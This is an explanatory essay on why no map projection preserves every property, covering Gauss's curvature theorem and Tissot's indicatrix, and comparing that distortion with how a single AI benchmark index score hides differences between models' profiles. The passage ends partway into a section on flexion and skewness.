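# Why no map projection preserves everything, and what a single AI benchmark score should disclose

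## Maps, benchmark scores and what it means to preserve a property

A map projection is a rule that assigns each point on the globe to a point on a flat map. Cartographers have published several hundred projections, and every one distorts something. The best known is the Mercator projection, which the Flemish cartographer Gerardus Mercator devised in 1569 for navigation at sea. It makes Greenland and Africa look about the same size, although Africa is about 14 times larger. ABC News' *UN General Assembly endorses a new world map* (2026) gave that comparison in September 2026, when the United Nations General Assembly voted to encourage maps that show the continents in their true proportions.

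Something similar happens when people rank AI models. Testers combine a model's results on many tests into one number, so two models can get the same number from quite different results. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with a score of 53. The table shows that score alongside some of the two models' other results. The figures for GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, are from Artificial Analysis (2026), published on September 4.

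| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 53 | 53 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work done by typing commands to a computer) | 59.1% | 52.0% |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows finished in full, with no rule broken) | 41.6% | 32.1% |
| Average cost per task in the index | $3.26 | $7.63 |

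Claude Fable 5.1 did better on other tests in the index, including AA-Briefcase (long office projects) and SciCode (scientific programming), which is how the totals could come out level. Some gaps in the table are more reliable than others. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so seven points amount to about five tasks, and chance may account for part of the difference. There are 657 office workflows, so a gap of more than nine points there is much harder to attribute to chance.

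### Four properties of a map

Snyder's *Map Projections* (1987), a U.S. Geological Survey manual, describes the properties a mapmaker can try to preserve. The four that matter here are area, shape, distance and direction. Some can be preserved over much more of the map than others.

Area is the simplest property. An equal-area projection keeps the relative areas of all regions, whatever their size or location, so a reader can compare the areas of Africa and Greenland, or of Belgium and Brazil. Snyder explains that a coin laid anywhere on such a map covers the same amount of the Earth's surface. The Mercator projection is not equal-area, and a coin laid on Greenland covers far less ground than the same coin laid on the Congo.

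"Shape" is a slightly misleading name for the next property, because some projections keep angles but no world map keeps the shapes of continents. Cartographers call a projection conformal if it keeps the angles at every point, so that two roads that cross at a right angle on the ground also cross at a right angle on the map. Even conformal projections usually fail at a few exceptional points, and Snyder and Voxland (1989), in *An Album of Map Projections*, give the poles on the Mercator projection as an example. Keeping angles also keeps the shapes of very small figures, such as a harbor or a small island, but not of large ones. The Mercator projection is conformal, but it enlarges the north of Greenland more than the south, so the outline of the whole island is wrong even though every small stretch of coast is nearly right. Snyder notes that conformality applies to single points and their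 immediate surroundings, while equal area applies to the whole map. No map can be both equal-area and conformal, because the globe is curved.

Distance is harder to keep than either. The scale factor is the length of a very short line on the map divided by its length on a globe drawn at the map's stated scale. If it were 1 at every point and in every direction, a ruler would give every distance correctly, but no flat map of the globe achieves this. Despite its name, an equidistant projection keeps distances only from one or two chosen points, or along chosen lines such as the meridians, and never between all pairs of points. On an equidistant map centered on the North Pole, a ruler gives the right distance from the pole to Cairo but not from Cairo to Lagos, because the map is centered on neither city.

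Direction has two meanings, which writers on maps often confuse. One is the way the shortest route sets out. An azimuthal projection preserves this for routes that start from its center, so someone there can use the map to tell which way to face for any other place on Earth. This property combines easily with others. Snyder notes that one azimuthal projection is also equal-area, another is conformal and another is equidistant.

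In the other sense, direction means a compass course. A ship that holds a constant compass bearing follows a rhumb line, and the Mercator projection is the one that shows every rhumb line as a straight line. A sailor could draw a straight line between any two ports, measure its angle from north and steer by that angle to arrive, though usually not by the shortest route. Sevillano Pires and Navarro (2026) write in *How do you make a map?* that the Mercator projection perfectly preserves direction. This is true of compass courses but would be wrong if applied to shortest routes, which generally appear on a Mercator map as curves.

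The same ambiguity affects a common way of sorting the properties. The textbook chapter *Map Projections* treats area and shape as major properties, which exclude each other, and distance and direction as minor ones, which can accompany any of the others but cannot be true everywhere on a map. This is correct for distance, and for direction if "direction" means the bearing of the shortest route. But a Mercator map gives the compass course between any two points it shows. So one has to specify what a reader will measure, and from where, before asking whether a map preserves a property.

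### Benchmarks, profiles and indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for testing AI systems. A typical benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks from fields such as software, science and security, which the model works on by giving a computer text commands. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times and reports the average share of attempts that succeed. By contrast, FrontierCode 2.0, described in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, has 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects, judged by whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

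The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out office workflows across simulated business programs. Each workflow has objectives to achieve and guardrails that must not be broken. A model earns partial credit for the objectives it completes, but breaking any guardrail reduces its score on that workflow to zero. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% under this rule. In the same runs, it finished 41.6% of the workflows completely and without breaking a guardrail, which is the figure in the table above. Both figures are correct, but the Intelligence Index uses the higher one, while an employer who needs every step done would care about the lower one.

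A model's profile is its scores on a set of benchmarks. An aggregate score, or index, is a single number computed from a profile. A benchmark's weight is how much it counts toward the index, and weights usually differ between benchmarks. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Terminal-Bench had a weight of 10%, so GPT-6 Astra's seven-point lead there amounted to only about 0.7 points on the index, which a rival could cancel with a modest lead elsewhere. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by a score, often an index.

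The index has since changed. Artificial Analysis says version 5.0.1 combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka keeps an online gallery of language models that shows category scores next to the total. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 and category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. None of the four is especially close to the total. Raschka calls these four numbers a profile, but each is an average over two or three benchmarks, so the full profile is longer and may be more uneven.

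An index score also means little without the version that produced it. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. Later that month, the same model scored 53 under version 4.3, because the company had replaced some of the tests, partly with harder ones. Models' scores do not all fall by the same amount. If they did, the change would be harmless, like redrawing a map at a smaller scale. In August, Willison (2026) wrote in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this small model had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Under version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* lists Luna at 37 and Qwen at 34. The August tie probably depended partly on which tests the index contained that month.

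### What it means to preserve something

A map projection preserves a property if measurements of it on the map, allowing for scale, match the globe. It preserves areas if the ratio of any two countries' areas is the same on the map as on the globe. It preserves angles if an angle measured on the map with a protractor equals the angle on the ground.

An index cannot preserve anything in quite this sense, because Claude Fable 5.1's score of 53 is not an amount of any quantity in the world. People mostly use index values to compare models, so it is natural to say that an index preserves a comparison between two models if it gives the same result as their full profiles would. If one model beats another on every benchmark in the set, a weighted average will put it ahead, and a reader who sees only the average will be right about which model leads on each test. But a reader who infers that the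 two models tied at 53 are equally good at terminal work is making a comparison that the index does not preserve.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that a model may decline to answer, is a smaller and simpler example of this loss. Artificial Analysis reports a model's accuracy, which is the share of questions it gets right, and its hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. As a share of all questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 percentage points more right answers and about 1.8 points more wrong ones. The two models tied on the benchmark's combined score, which hides this difference. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible should prefer the newer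 model, while someone for whom a confident error is worse than no answer has reason to prefer the older one.

This definition has a limit that the definition for maps lacks. Africa is larger than Greenland regardless of any map, so the Mercator projection can be wrong about their relative sizes. If one model leads on terminal work and another on scientific programming, their profiles alone do not determine which is better overall. Somebody has to decide how much each ability counts, and the resulting index then defines "better overall". An index can therefore be wrong only about a more specific comparison, such as which model does better on a named benchmark or which would serve better for a particular job.

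Omission is different from distortion. GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per task as Claude Fable 5.1, but their tied scores of 53 don't show this. Cost is not one of the benchmarks, so the index omits it rather than misstating it. The index also omits performance in languages other than English, which Artificial Analysis measures separately. Similarly, many maps show horizontal position but not elevation. This may well surprise a hiker, but it would be odd to blame the projection.

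### What a publisher owes the reader

According to Global Issues' *UN tells the world* (2026), a reprinted UN news report, a nonbinding General Assembly resolution encourages governments, schools and technology companies to choose an equal-area map wherever readers will compare sizes, and to teach people what a flat map cannot show correctly. The resolution does not ban the Mercator projection. It passed by 164 votes to one. The United States, which cast the vote against, objected to the language about reparations and "cognitive justice" and described the resolution as part of a radical ideological project, but the report mentions no American objection to the geometry.

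Teaching a map's limitations is a kind of disclosure, and there is a clear case for requiring the same for an AI index. Must anyone who publishes a single score also say which comparisons it gets wrong?

Artificial Analysis already publishes the index's weights and the separate benchmark results. When it announced the tie at 53, it added that the overall scores reflect different strengths and named tests on which each model leads. In its description of the method, although the company claims that the index is more useful for comparing models than any other existing metric, it warns that the index, like all evaluation metrics, has limitations and may not apply to every use. That warning is true of every index, so readers learn nothing specific about this one from it. The separate results are far more informative, but readers don't see them when a headline or an advertisement repeats only the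 number 53.

A complete list of the failures would be too long to be useful. A hundred models and nine benchmarks give 44,550 comparisons of one model with another on one test, and a reader who wanted to go through them probably wouldn't have asked for a single score. But a publisher could realistically attach to an index a short account of where it goes wrong and by how much. Cartographers have had such an account for maps since the nineteenth century.

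## Why a globe cannot be flattened without distortion

Every flat map of the Earth is distorted, even with perfect surveying and drawing, because a sphere and a plane have different geometries. Comparing a circle's radius with its circumference on each surface reveals the difference.

### A circle that comes out too short

Suppose someone at the North Pole marks every place exactly r kilometers away along the ground. On a flat surface, these places would form a circle with a circumference of 2πr. On a sphere of radius R, the circumference is 2πR sin(r/R). The lines from the Earth's center to the pole and to any point on the circle meet at an angle of r/R radians, so the circle runs around the Earth's axis at a distance of R sin(r/R). The sine of a positive angle is always smaller than the angle, so the circle is always shorter than 2πr.

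The Earth's radius is about 6,371 km, so a circle 5,000 km from the pole, measured along the surface, is about 28,290 km around. A flat circle with a 5,000 km radius is 31,416 km around, which makes the circle on the globe about 10% shorter.

Now suppose that a flat map kept all distances, allowing for scale. Every point on the circle would also be 5,000 km from the pole on the map, so the map would show a flat circle with a circumference of 31,416 km. But a map that keeps all distances also keeps the lengths of curves, because a curve is in effect a chain of very short straight lines. The circumference on the map would therefore also have to be 28,290 km. The circumference cannot have both values, so no such map exists. The same argument works for a circle of any size around any point on the globe.

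For small circles, however, the difference is tiny. It is roughly r²/6R² of the flat circumference, so a radius ten times smaller makes that share a hundred times smaller. At r = 100 km, the difference is about 0.004%, or 26 meters in 628 km. Around a town 10 km across, it is about 3 millimeters. Snyder notes that typical map paper can expand by more than 1% when humidity rises by 60%, so humidity can distort a printed town plan far more than the Earth's curvature does. The mapmaker still has to choose a suitable projection, because some distort even a single town badly.

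### What Euler proved, and what the Greeks already knew

Many books credit this impossibility to the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler, who wrote *On the representation of spherical surfaces on a plane* in 1775 and published it in 1778. *Map Drawing and Foliations of the Sphere* (Papadopoulos, 2020) argues that the credit belongs some 1,600 years earlier. The result follows immediately from theorems about triangles in the *Spherics* of Menelaus, a Greek mathematician of the first and second centuries.

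One of those theorems concerns the angles of a triangle, which add up to 180° on a flat surface but always to more on a sphere. For example, the North Pole and two points a quarter of the way around the equator from each other form a triangle with three right angles, or 270° in all.

Another theorem needs only distances. In a flat triangle, the line that joins the midpoints of two sides is exactly half as long as the third side, while on a sphere it is longer than half. Each side of the triangle just described is about 10,008 km long, so half a side is about 5,004 km, but the midpoints of the two sides that meet at the pole are about 6,672 km apart by the shortest route. A map that kept all distances would have to keep the midpoints in the middle of their sides and put them 6,672 km apart, which is impossible on a plane.

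Euler wrote that no "perfect" map of the sphere exists, but did not define the word. Papadopoulos works out its meaning from Euler's calculations. A perfect map would preserve very short lengths along every meridian and parallel, and the right angles at which these lines cross. Euler expressed these conditions as a system of partial differential equations and showed that it has no solution. Charitos and Papadoperakis have since given a precise version of the result, with a detailed proof, in *On the non-existence of a perfect map from the 2-sphere*.

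Papadopoulos considers the results in Euler's memoir much stronger than the one usually attributed to it, but for this theorem the difference seems slight. If a smooth map preserves the right angles between meridians and parallels, and preserves short lengths along both, then Pythagoras' theorem gives the right length for every other short line, so the map preserves all lengths anyway. Euler's next step was more original. Having ruled out a perfect map, he looked for good imperfect ones and studied conformal and equal-area maps as separate classes.

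### Curvature and Gauss's theorem

These arguments show that you can't flatten a sphere without distortion, but they don't explain why you can peel the label off a can, which is also curved, and lay it flat without stretching it. The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss explained this in *General Investigations of Curved Surfaces of 1827 and 1825* (1902), the English translation of work that includes a paper presented in Göttingen in October 1827. According to ThatsMaths' *Gaussian Curvature* (2018), surveying and map-making inspired the work.

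Gauss defined a measure of how curved a surface is at a point. Planes containing the line perpendicular to the surface at that point cut the surface along different curves. Each curve has a radius of curvature, the radius of the circle that fits it most closely there. A tight bend has a small radius, and a straight line has an infinite one. The Gaussian curvature is 1 divided by the product of the two extreme radii, and it is negative if the two corresponding curves bend in opposite directions, as on a saddle.

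On a sphere, every slice is a circle of radius R, so the Gaussian curvature is 1/R² everywhere. On a cylinder, the slice along the length is a straight line, which has infinite radius, so the Gaussian curvature is zero. It is also zero on a plane and on a cone, except at the cone's tip.

Bending a surface can change the radii. Rolling up a sheet of paper, for instance, changes its radius in one direction from infinite to finite. But Gauss proved that the curvature computed from the product of the radii stays the same at every point, as long as the surface bends without stretching. This is the Theorema Egregium, Latin for "remarkable theorem".

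The proof depends on finding another formula for the same quantity. Label the points of a surface with two coordinates, p and q, as latitude and longitude label the points of the Earth. The squared length of a very short line is then

E dp² + 2F dp dq + G dq²,

where dp and dq are the changes in the coordinates along the line, and E, F and G may vary from place to place. Gauss showed, after a long calculation, that one can compute the curvature from E, F, G and their first and second derivatives alone. If one surface fits onto another with every length unchanged, then E, F and G are the same for both, and so is the curvature.

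The formula becomes short if the surface looks the same in every direction from a fixed point and the coordinates are the distance r and direction from that point. If the circle at distance r has circumference 2πg(r), the Gaussian curvature is −g″/g, where g″ is the second derivative of g. On a plane, g(r) = r, so g″ and the curvature are both zero. On a sphere of radius R, g(r) = R sin(r/R), and the curvature is 1/R². The missing 3,126 km in the earlier example is therefore a sign of the Earth's curvature, which a surveyor could in principle detect with a measuring tape.

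Surveyors can also detect the Earth's curvature from angles. Gauss gave the example of a triangle on the Earth's surface, roughly 110 km across, whose angles add up to almost fifteen seconds of arc (about 0.004 of a degree) more than 180°.

A map that kept all distances would need the same Gaussian curvature as the globe, but the globe's curvature is positive and the map's is zero. Drawing the map at a smaller scale doesn't help, since a small globe is still curved. The Earth's slight flattening at the poles doesn't change this either. The Earth's curvature varies a little from place to place but is positive everywhere, so the theorem covers the real Earth more directly than Menelaus' results about perfect spheres do.

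The theorem also explains why books about maps so often use cylinders and cones. Many projections work as if the mapmaker transferred the globe's features to a cylinder or cone and then unrolled it. Unrolling adds no distortion, so all the distortion comes from the transfer. Picturing the transfer as a lamp inside a glass globe projecting onto a cylinder wrapped around it can mislead, because Snyder and Voxland point out that no such geometric projection gives the parallels of a Mercator map, whose spacing comes from a formula.

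### Why no map keeps both areas and angles

A map that is both conformal and equal-area must also preserve all distances, as a short proof shows. A mapmaker therefore can't keep both properties by giving up on distances.

1. Take a very small square anywhere on the globe. On the map, let one pair of its sides have a scale factor of a and the other pair a scale factor of b. A conformal map keeps the corners square, so the result is a rectangle. The diagonals of the original square cross at right angles, so those of the rectangle must do so too, which happens only if a = b. By Pythagoras' theorem, the scale factor is then the same in every other direction from that point. Call it k.
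2. A small square with sides of length s on the globe has sides of length ks on the map. Its area therefore changes by a factor of k².
3. On an equal-area map, areas change by the same factor everywhere, so k² has the same value at every point. Since k is positive, it too has the same value at every point.
4. All short lines therefore change length by the same factor, wherever they are and whichever way they run. The map keeps the lengths of all curves, including the shortest routes between nearby points, so it keeps all distances within a small enough region. The circle argument rules this out.

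The proof applies to any patch of the globe, however small, so even a map of one county cannot be both exactly conformal and exactly equal-area. It does not rule out having both properties along a line. Snyder and Voxland describe the sinusoidal projection, which is equal-area and also has no distortion of angles along the equator or its central meridian.

On a rectangular world map that draws every parallel as long as the equator, preserving angles conflicts with preserving areas. The parallel at 60° north is half as long as the equator on the globe, so the map must stretch it by a factor of 2. The mapmaker can choose only the north-south scale factor. At 60° north, this factor must be 2 to preserve angles, as on the Mercator projection, but 1/2 to preserve areas. A factor of 1 gives the right distances along the meridians, but preserves neither angles nor areas.

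### Which properties can go together

Several pairs of properties from area, shape, distance and direction are compatible, although popular summaries often wrongly say that a mapmaker may pick only one of the four. The table below extends one in Snyder and Voxland. "Distances" and "directions" here mean distances and shortest-route directions from one chosen center, and "compass courses" means those between all pairs of places on the map.

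| Properties | Can one map keep them all? | Example or reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Areas and angles | No | The scale factor would be the same everywhere |
| Areas and distances | Yes | Werner projection, centered on a pole |
| Areas and directions | Yes | Lambert azimuthal equal-area projection |
| Angles and distances | No | The scale factor would again be the same everywhere |
| Angles and directions | Yes | Stereographic projection |
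| Distances and directions | Yes | Azimuthal equidistant projection |
| Angles and compass courses | Yes | Mercator projection |
| Areas and compass courses | No | Correct courses everywhere would make the map conformal |
| Areas, distances and directions | No | Distances and directions already fix the whole map |

The last row is easy to miss because a map can preserve any two of areas, distances from the center and directions from the center. An azimuthal projection fixes the direction of each place from the center, so the mapmaker chooses only its distance. The azimuthal equidistant projection puts a place 5,000 km from the center at 5,000 km, at the map's scale. Lambert's azimuthal equal-area projection puts it at 2R sin(r/2R), or about 4,873 km, where R is the Earth's radius and r is the 5,000 km distance, because a flat disc with that radius has the same area as the part of the globe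 within 5,000 km of the center. The stereographic projection, which preserves angles, usually puts it at 2R tan(r/2R), or about 5,274 km. Rescaling a whole map can make two of these figures agree at one distance from the center, but not at all distances.

The Werner projection preserves both areas and distances from the pole, but it distorts directions. On this heart-shaped map, the parallels are arcs centered on the pole and spaced at their true distances from it, so a ruler gives the right distance from the pole to any place. But all the meridians except the central one are curved, so the ruler's edge does not follow the shortest route on the ground.

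A conformal map, which preserves angles, cannot also show correct distances from its center. If it did, circles around the center on the globe would become flat circles with the same radii. The shortest routes out from the center cross those circles at right angles on the globe, so they would do the same on the map and appear as straight lines with a scale factor of 1. Because the map is conformal, the scale factor would then be 1 in every direction, which is impossible. A conformal map can still have correct lengths along a chosen line, as the Mercator projection can along the equator.

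The Mercator projection, by contrast, preserves angles, and this helps it show constant compass courses as straight lines. A ship on such a course crosses every meridian at the same angle. The map's meridians are parallel straight lines and its angles are correct, so the course must also be a straight line.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no flat map can keep all distances at a single scale, however small the region of the globe it covers. It follows that no flat map can preserve both areas and angles. Cutting the globe into pieces does not remove the distortion, because each piece is still curved. Narrower pieces can lie flatter, like thin strips of orange peel, but the cuts separate more places that are neighbors on the ground.

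A mapmaker can still preserve many distances exactly. Papadopoulos describes a 1745 map of the Russian Empire by the French astronomer and geographer Joseph-Nicolas Delisle, whom Euler had assisted. The map shows correct distances along every meridian and along two parallels, 47°30′ and 62°30′ north, but it does not preserve distances along other routes.

Errors on such routes vary widely from place to place. In *Map projection*, Yang (2021) tested an equidistant cylindrical map, which shows correct distances along the meridians and the equator. Between a point in Libya and one in northeastern Brazil, the map gave 7,676 km instead of the true 7,502 km, an error of 2.3%. This error comes from the projection itself. Yang suggests that the Earth's departure from a perfect sphere may be partly responsible, but a calculation on a perfect sphere also gives 7,502 km. Errors can be much larger farther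 from the equator. For two places at 60° north and 90° of longitude apart, the same map gives 10,008 km, while the shortest route is about 4,605 km.

A projection distorts the globe without destroying information. Anyone who knows the projection's formula can use positions on the map to recover latitudes and longitudes, and from those the true distances. The profile behind an index score cannot be recovered from the score, because an index reduces many numbers to one. That loss does not depend on anything like curvature, and neither do the impossibility results for rankings.

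The theorem does not determine which kind of distortion matters most, or how much distortion a map has at a particular point, which must be measured separately. A mapmaker may also give up more than geometry requires. The Robinson projection, a common choice for world maps, is neither conformal nor equal-area, and Snyder and Voxland note that no point on it is free of distortion. They also accept that a map with none of the usual properties may be perfectly satisfactory, and that a map with one of them may be a poor choice.

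## How Tissot's indicatrix measures distortion at a point

At most points on most maps, the scale factor depends on direction. A map may stretch short east–west lines to twice their proper length and leave short north–south lines unchanged, so no single scale factor can describe the distortion there. Tissot's indicatrix, the ellipse that a very small circle on the globe becomes on the map, shows the scale factor in every direction. If the ellipse is larger than the original circle, the map enlarges areas around that point, and if it is flattened, the map changes angles.

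### Tissot's papers

Nicolas-Auguste Tissot was a French army engineer who became a teacher. Papadopoulos (2020) writes in *A note on Nicolas-Auguste Tissot* that Tissot taught geodesy, the measurement of the Earth, at the École Polytechnique in Paris. He also examined applicants to the school, including the mathematician Henri Poincaré.

Tissot announced his theory in November 1859, in a short note to the French Academy of Sciences that contained no proofs, and added two more notes in 1860. Papadopoulos reports in *Nicolas-Auguste Tissot* (2016) that one of these compared 12 projections or families of projections, with formulas for the distortion of angles, distances and areas on each. Two other mathematicians published proofs of Tissot's results before he did. Tissot published his own in installments from 1878 to 1880, and then in a 337-page book in 1881. The date of 1871 that some accounts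 give for the indicatrix is probably a slip for 1881, since Papadopoulos lists no work by Tissot from 1871 and Snyder gives 1859 and 1881.

Tissot wanted to find the best projection for a given country, which he argued depends on the country's shape as well as its size. He thought that maps for public services, and especially for the army, should above all show angles correctly. The ellipse let him compare projections by angular distortion and other measures. It was still in use in 1989, when Snyder and Voxland chose it as their main way of comparing distortion, although Papadopoulos writes that geographers used it only until the middle of the twentieth century.

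### Why a small circle becomes an ellipse

A short piece of any smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification. Similarly, over a small enough patch of ground, a smooth projection turns a grid of equal squares into a grid of equal parallelograms, apart from errors that become negligible as the patch shrinks. This can fail at a few exceptional points.

The next step is to find two directions that cross at a right angle both on the ground and on the map. Adams (1919), in *General Theory of Polyconic Projections*, gives an argument based on Tissot's book. If two lines through a point are perpendicular on the ground but not on the map, they form an acute angle on one side and an obtuse angle on the other on the map. Rotating the pair by a quarter turn on the ground moves the right angle into the place of its neighbor, so the corresponding angle on the map changes from acute to obtuse.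 Because this change is continuous, the angle on the map must be exactly 90° at some moment during the rotation.

Let these two directions be the axes, and let a and b be the scale factors along them, with a at least as large as b. A point on a small circle of radius 1, at an angle u from the first axis, has coordinates (cos u, sin u). The map moves it to (a cos u, b sin u). All such points satisfy

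X²/a² + Y²/b² = 1,

which is the equation of an ellipse. Its semi-axes, or half its longest and shortest diameters, are a and b. These are also the greatest and smallest scale factors at that point. If they are equal, the ellipse is a circle and the map keeps all angles there.

Tissot described the same result as a tilted disc, which looks like an ellipse from directly above. Near any ordinary point, a projection has the same effect as tilting the ground by an angle whose cosine is b/a, viewing it from directly above, and enlarging the view by a factor of a.

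### From the projection's formula to the ellipse

A projection's formula converts a place's latitude φ and longitude λ into map coordinates x and y. R is the radius of a globe drawn at the map's stated scale, and angles are in radians. The size and shape of the ellipse then follow from four partial derivatives, the rates at which x and y each change with latitude and with longitude.

1. A small change dφ in latitude covers a distance of R dφ on the globe. On the map, x changes by (∂x/∂φ) dφ and y by (∂y/∂φ) dφ. Pythagoras' theorem gives the length on the map, so the scale factor along the meridian is

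   h = (1/R) √[(∂x/∂φ)² + (∂y/∂φ)²].

2. A parallel has a radius of R cos φ, so a small change dλ in longitude covers R cos φ dλ on the globe. The scale factor along the parallel is

   k = (1/(R cos φ)) √[(∂x/∂λ)² + (∂y/∂λ)²].

3. The meridian and parallel cross on the map at an angle θ′, where

   sin θ′ = [(∂x/∂λ)(∂y/∂φ) − (∂x/∂φ)(∂y/∂λ)] / (R² h k cos φ).

4. A small square with sides along the meridian and parallel becomes a parallelogram whose sides are h and k times as long and meet at the angle θ′. Its area therefore changes by a factor of s = hk sin θ′. The circle's area changes by the same factor, and an ellipse with semi-axes a and b has ab times the area of a circle of radius 1, so s = ab.

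5. The squares of the scale factors in any two perpendicular directions on the ground have the same total. In a direction at an angle u from the long axis, the square is a² cos² u + b² sin² u, and in the perpendicular direction it is a² sin² u + b² cos² u. These add up to a² + b², so h² + k² = a² + b². Combining this with ab = hk sin θ′ gives

   a + b = √(h² + k² + 2hk sin θ′) and a − b = √(h² + k² − 2hk sin θ′).

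   Half the sum of these two values is a, and half their difference is b.

The last quantity is ω, the greatest change that the map makes to any angle at the point. A line at an angle u from the long axis on the ground makes an angle u′ with it on the map, where tan u′ = (b/a) tan u. Every line that is not on an axis therefore swings toward the long axis. Adams derives the size of the swing from

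sin(u − u′) = [(a − b)/(a + b)] sin(u + u′).

The right side is greatest when u and u′ add up to 90°, and the swing is then arcsin[(a − b)/(a + b)]. Two lines placed symmetrically on either side of the long axis can both swing by this amount, which changes the angle between them by

ω = 2 arcsin[(a − b)/(a + b)].

Books differ in their use of the symbol. Adams uses ω for the swing of a single line, which is half the value here.

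On a map that changes angles, the angle that changes most is never a right angle on the ground. Meridians and parallels cross at right angles on the globe, so the angle between them is never the one that changes most, as Tissot pointed out in 1860. A map whose grid lines all cross at right angles may still distort other angles badly.

### Three projections at 60° north

The Mercator projection, Lambert's cylindrical equal-area projection and the equirectangular projection can all use the formula x = Rλ, which gives k = 2 at 60° north. Differentiating the formulas for y in the table gives the three north–south scale factors described earlier, h = 2, 0.5 and 1 respectively. Meridians and parallels cross at right angles on all three maps, so a is the larger of h and k, and b is the smaller.

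| Projection | y | h | k | s | ω | What it keeps at 60° north |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercator | R ln tan(π/4 + φ/2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0° | Angles |
| Lambert's cylindrical equal-area | R sin φ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73.7° | Areas |
| Equirectangular | Rφ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 38.9° | Lengths along the meridian |

At 60° latitude on a Mercator map, the ellipse is a circle with twice the diameter it would have at the equator. The map preserves the shapes of small features, but a small lake there covers four times as much of the map as a lake of the same size at the equator.

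At 60° north, Lambert's projection draws an ellipse four times as wide as it is tall, with the same area as the original circle. Suppose two straight roads leave a village there, one 26.6° east of north and the other 26.6° west. They are 53.1° apart on the ground but 126.9° on the map. Short stretches of both roads still have the right length on the map. Adams proves that the scale factor along the two lines whose angle changes most is always √(ab), which is 1 everywhere on this projection.

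On the equirectangular map, the ellipse is twice as wide as it is tall. This map enlarges areas less than the Mercator projection does and changes angles less than Lambert's does, and it is the only one of the three that keeps north–south lengths. The ellipse shows the size of each error, but it doesn't show whether doubling an area is worse than changing an angle by 39°.

These figures treat the Earth as a sphere, which makes little difference for most purposes. Snyder calculates the Mercator projection's scale factor at 35° north as 1.2208 on a sphere and 1.2194 on a slightly flattened Earth, a difference of about 0.1%.

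The calculation matters more when meridians and parallels do not cross at right angles. On the equal-area sinusoidal projection, x = Rλ cos φ and y = Rφ, with λ measured from the central meridian. At φ = 60° and λ = 90°, h is about 1.69 and k is 1, but the grid lines cross at 36.3°. The formulas give a = 1.89, b = 0.53 and ω = 68.4°. Someone who measured only along the grid lines would find one correct length and one that was 69% too long, but would miss that the map shortens lines in another direction by almost half.

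### The ellipse as a picture of the metric tensor

Gauss's expression for the squared length of a short line also works with the map's own coordinates. It then converts a short step on the map, dx across and dy up, into its true length ds on the globe:

ds² = E dx² + 2F dx dy + G dy².

Mathematicians call E, F and G together the metric tensor, which is the rule for finding the true length of any short line on the map. The ellipse also has three quantities: its two semi-axes and the direction of the longer one. Goldberg and Gott (2008) note in *Flexion and Skewness in Map Projections of the Earth* that the ellipse contains essentially the same information as the metric tensor.

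On Lambert's projection, the rule for true length at 60° north is ds² = dx²/4 + 4 dy². A step with a true length of 1 is therefore 2 units long on the map if it points due east and half a unit long if it points due north. If all the steps of true length 1 are drawn from a single point, their ends form an ellipse with semi-axes of 2 and 0.5, which is the indicatrix. On the Mercator map, the rule at the same latitude is ds² = (dx² + dy²)/4, and the ends form a circle of radius 2.

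Together, the ellipses at every point of a map determine the true length of every line on it, and therefore the curvature of the globe. But a single ellipse determines lengths only very near its point, and a printed map has room for only a few ellipses. Snyder and Voxland draw them every 30° of latitude and longitude and leave out the poles.

A map reader has to estimate the distortion between the points where ellipses are drawn, which is usually safe because the ellipses change smoothly from place to place. The nearest equivalent to an ellipse for an AI index is the residual, the difference between a model's actual score on a benchmark and the score its index value predicts. However, a small residual on one benchmark does not guarantee a small one on another.

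### False Tissot images

A true indicatrix represents an infinitely small circle on the globe, so mapmakers calculate the ellipse for a point and enlarge it to make it visible. Projecting large circles from the globe along with the coastlines is easier and produces similar shapes, but those shapes show distortion over an area rather than at a single point.

Tobias Jung, who runs a website about map projections, used this method for years. In *False Tissot Images* (2021), he explains that he did not know at first that the images were not true indicatrices. One set of circles had a radius of about four degrees, or 444 km. On the Winkel tripel projection, a common choice for world maps, the differences from the true ellipses are almost invisible, even near the corners.

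They are obvious on the Hobo-Dyer projection, a cylindrical equal-area map. Near the poles, some of the projected circles are egg-shaped, with one end more sharply curved than the other. A true indicatrix can't have this shape, because an ellipse is symmetrical. Jung reports that the greatest angular change is 30° at the northern edge of one circle near the South Pole and about 77° at its southern edge. The projection's formula gives these values at 52.5° and 67.5° south, so this circle was about 15° across, wider than the four-degree ones. The true value at its center, 60° south, is about 51°, which is far from the value at either edge.

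Jung kept the large circles anyway because they still show where and how a projection distorts, which seems reasonable for a picture. But the formula for ω assumes that the distortion is the same throughout the figure, so it does not apply to measurements of an egg-shaped outline.

### Flexion and skewness

Large circles also reveal two kinds of distortion that no single ellipse can show. A map can bend a straight route, which Goldberg and Gott call flexion, or stretch one half of it more than the other, which they call skewness.

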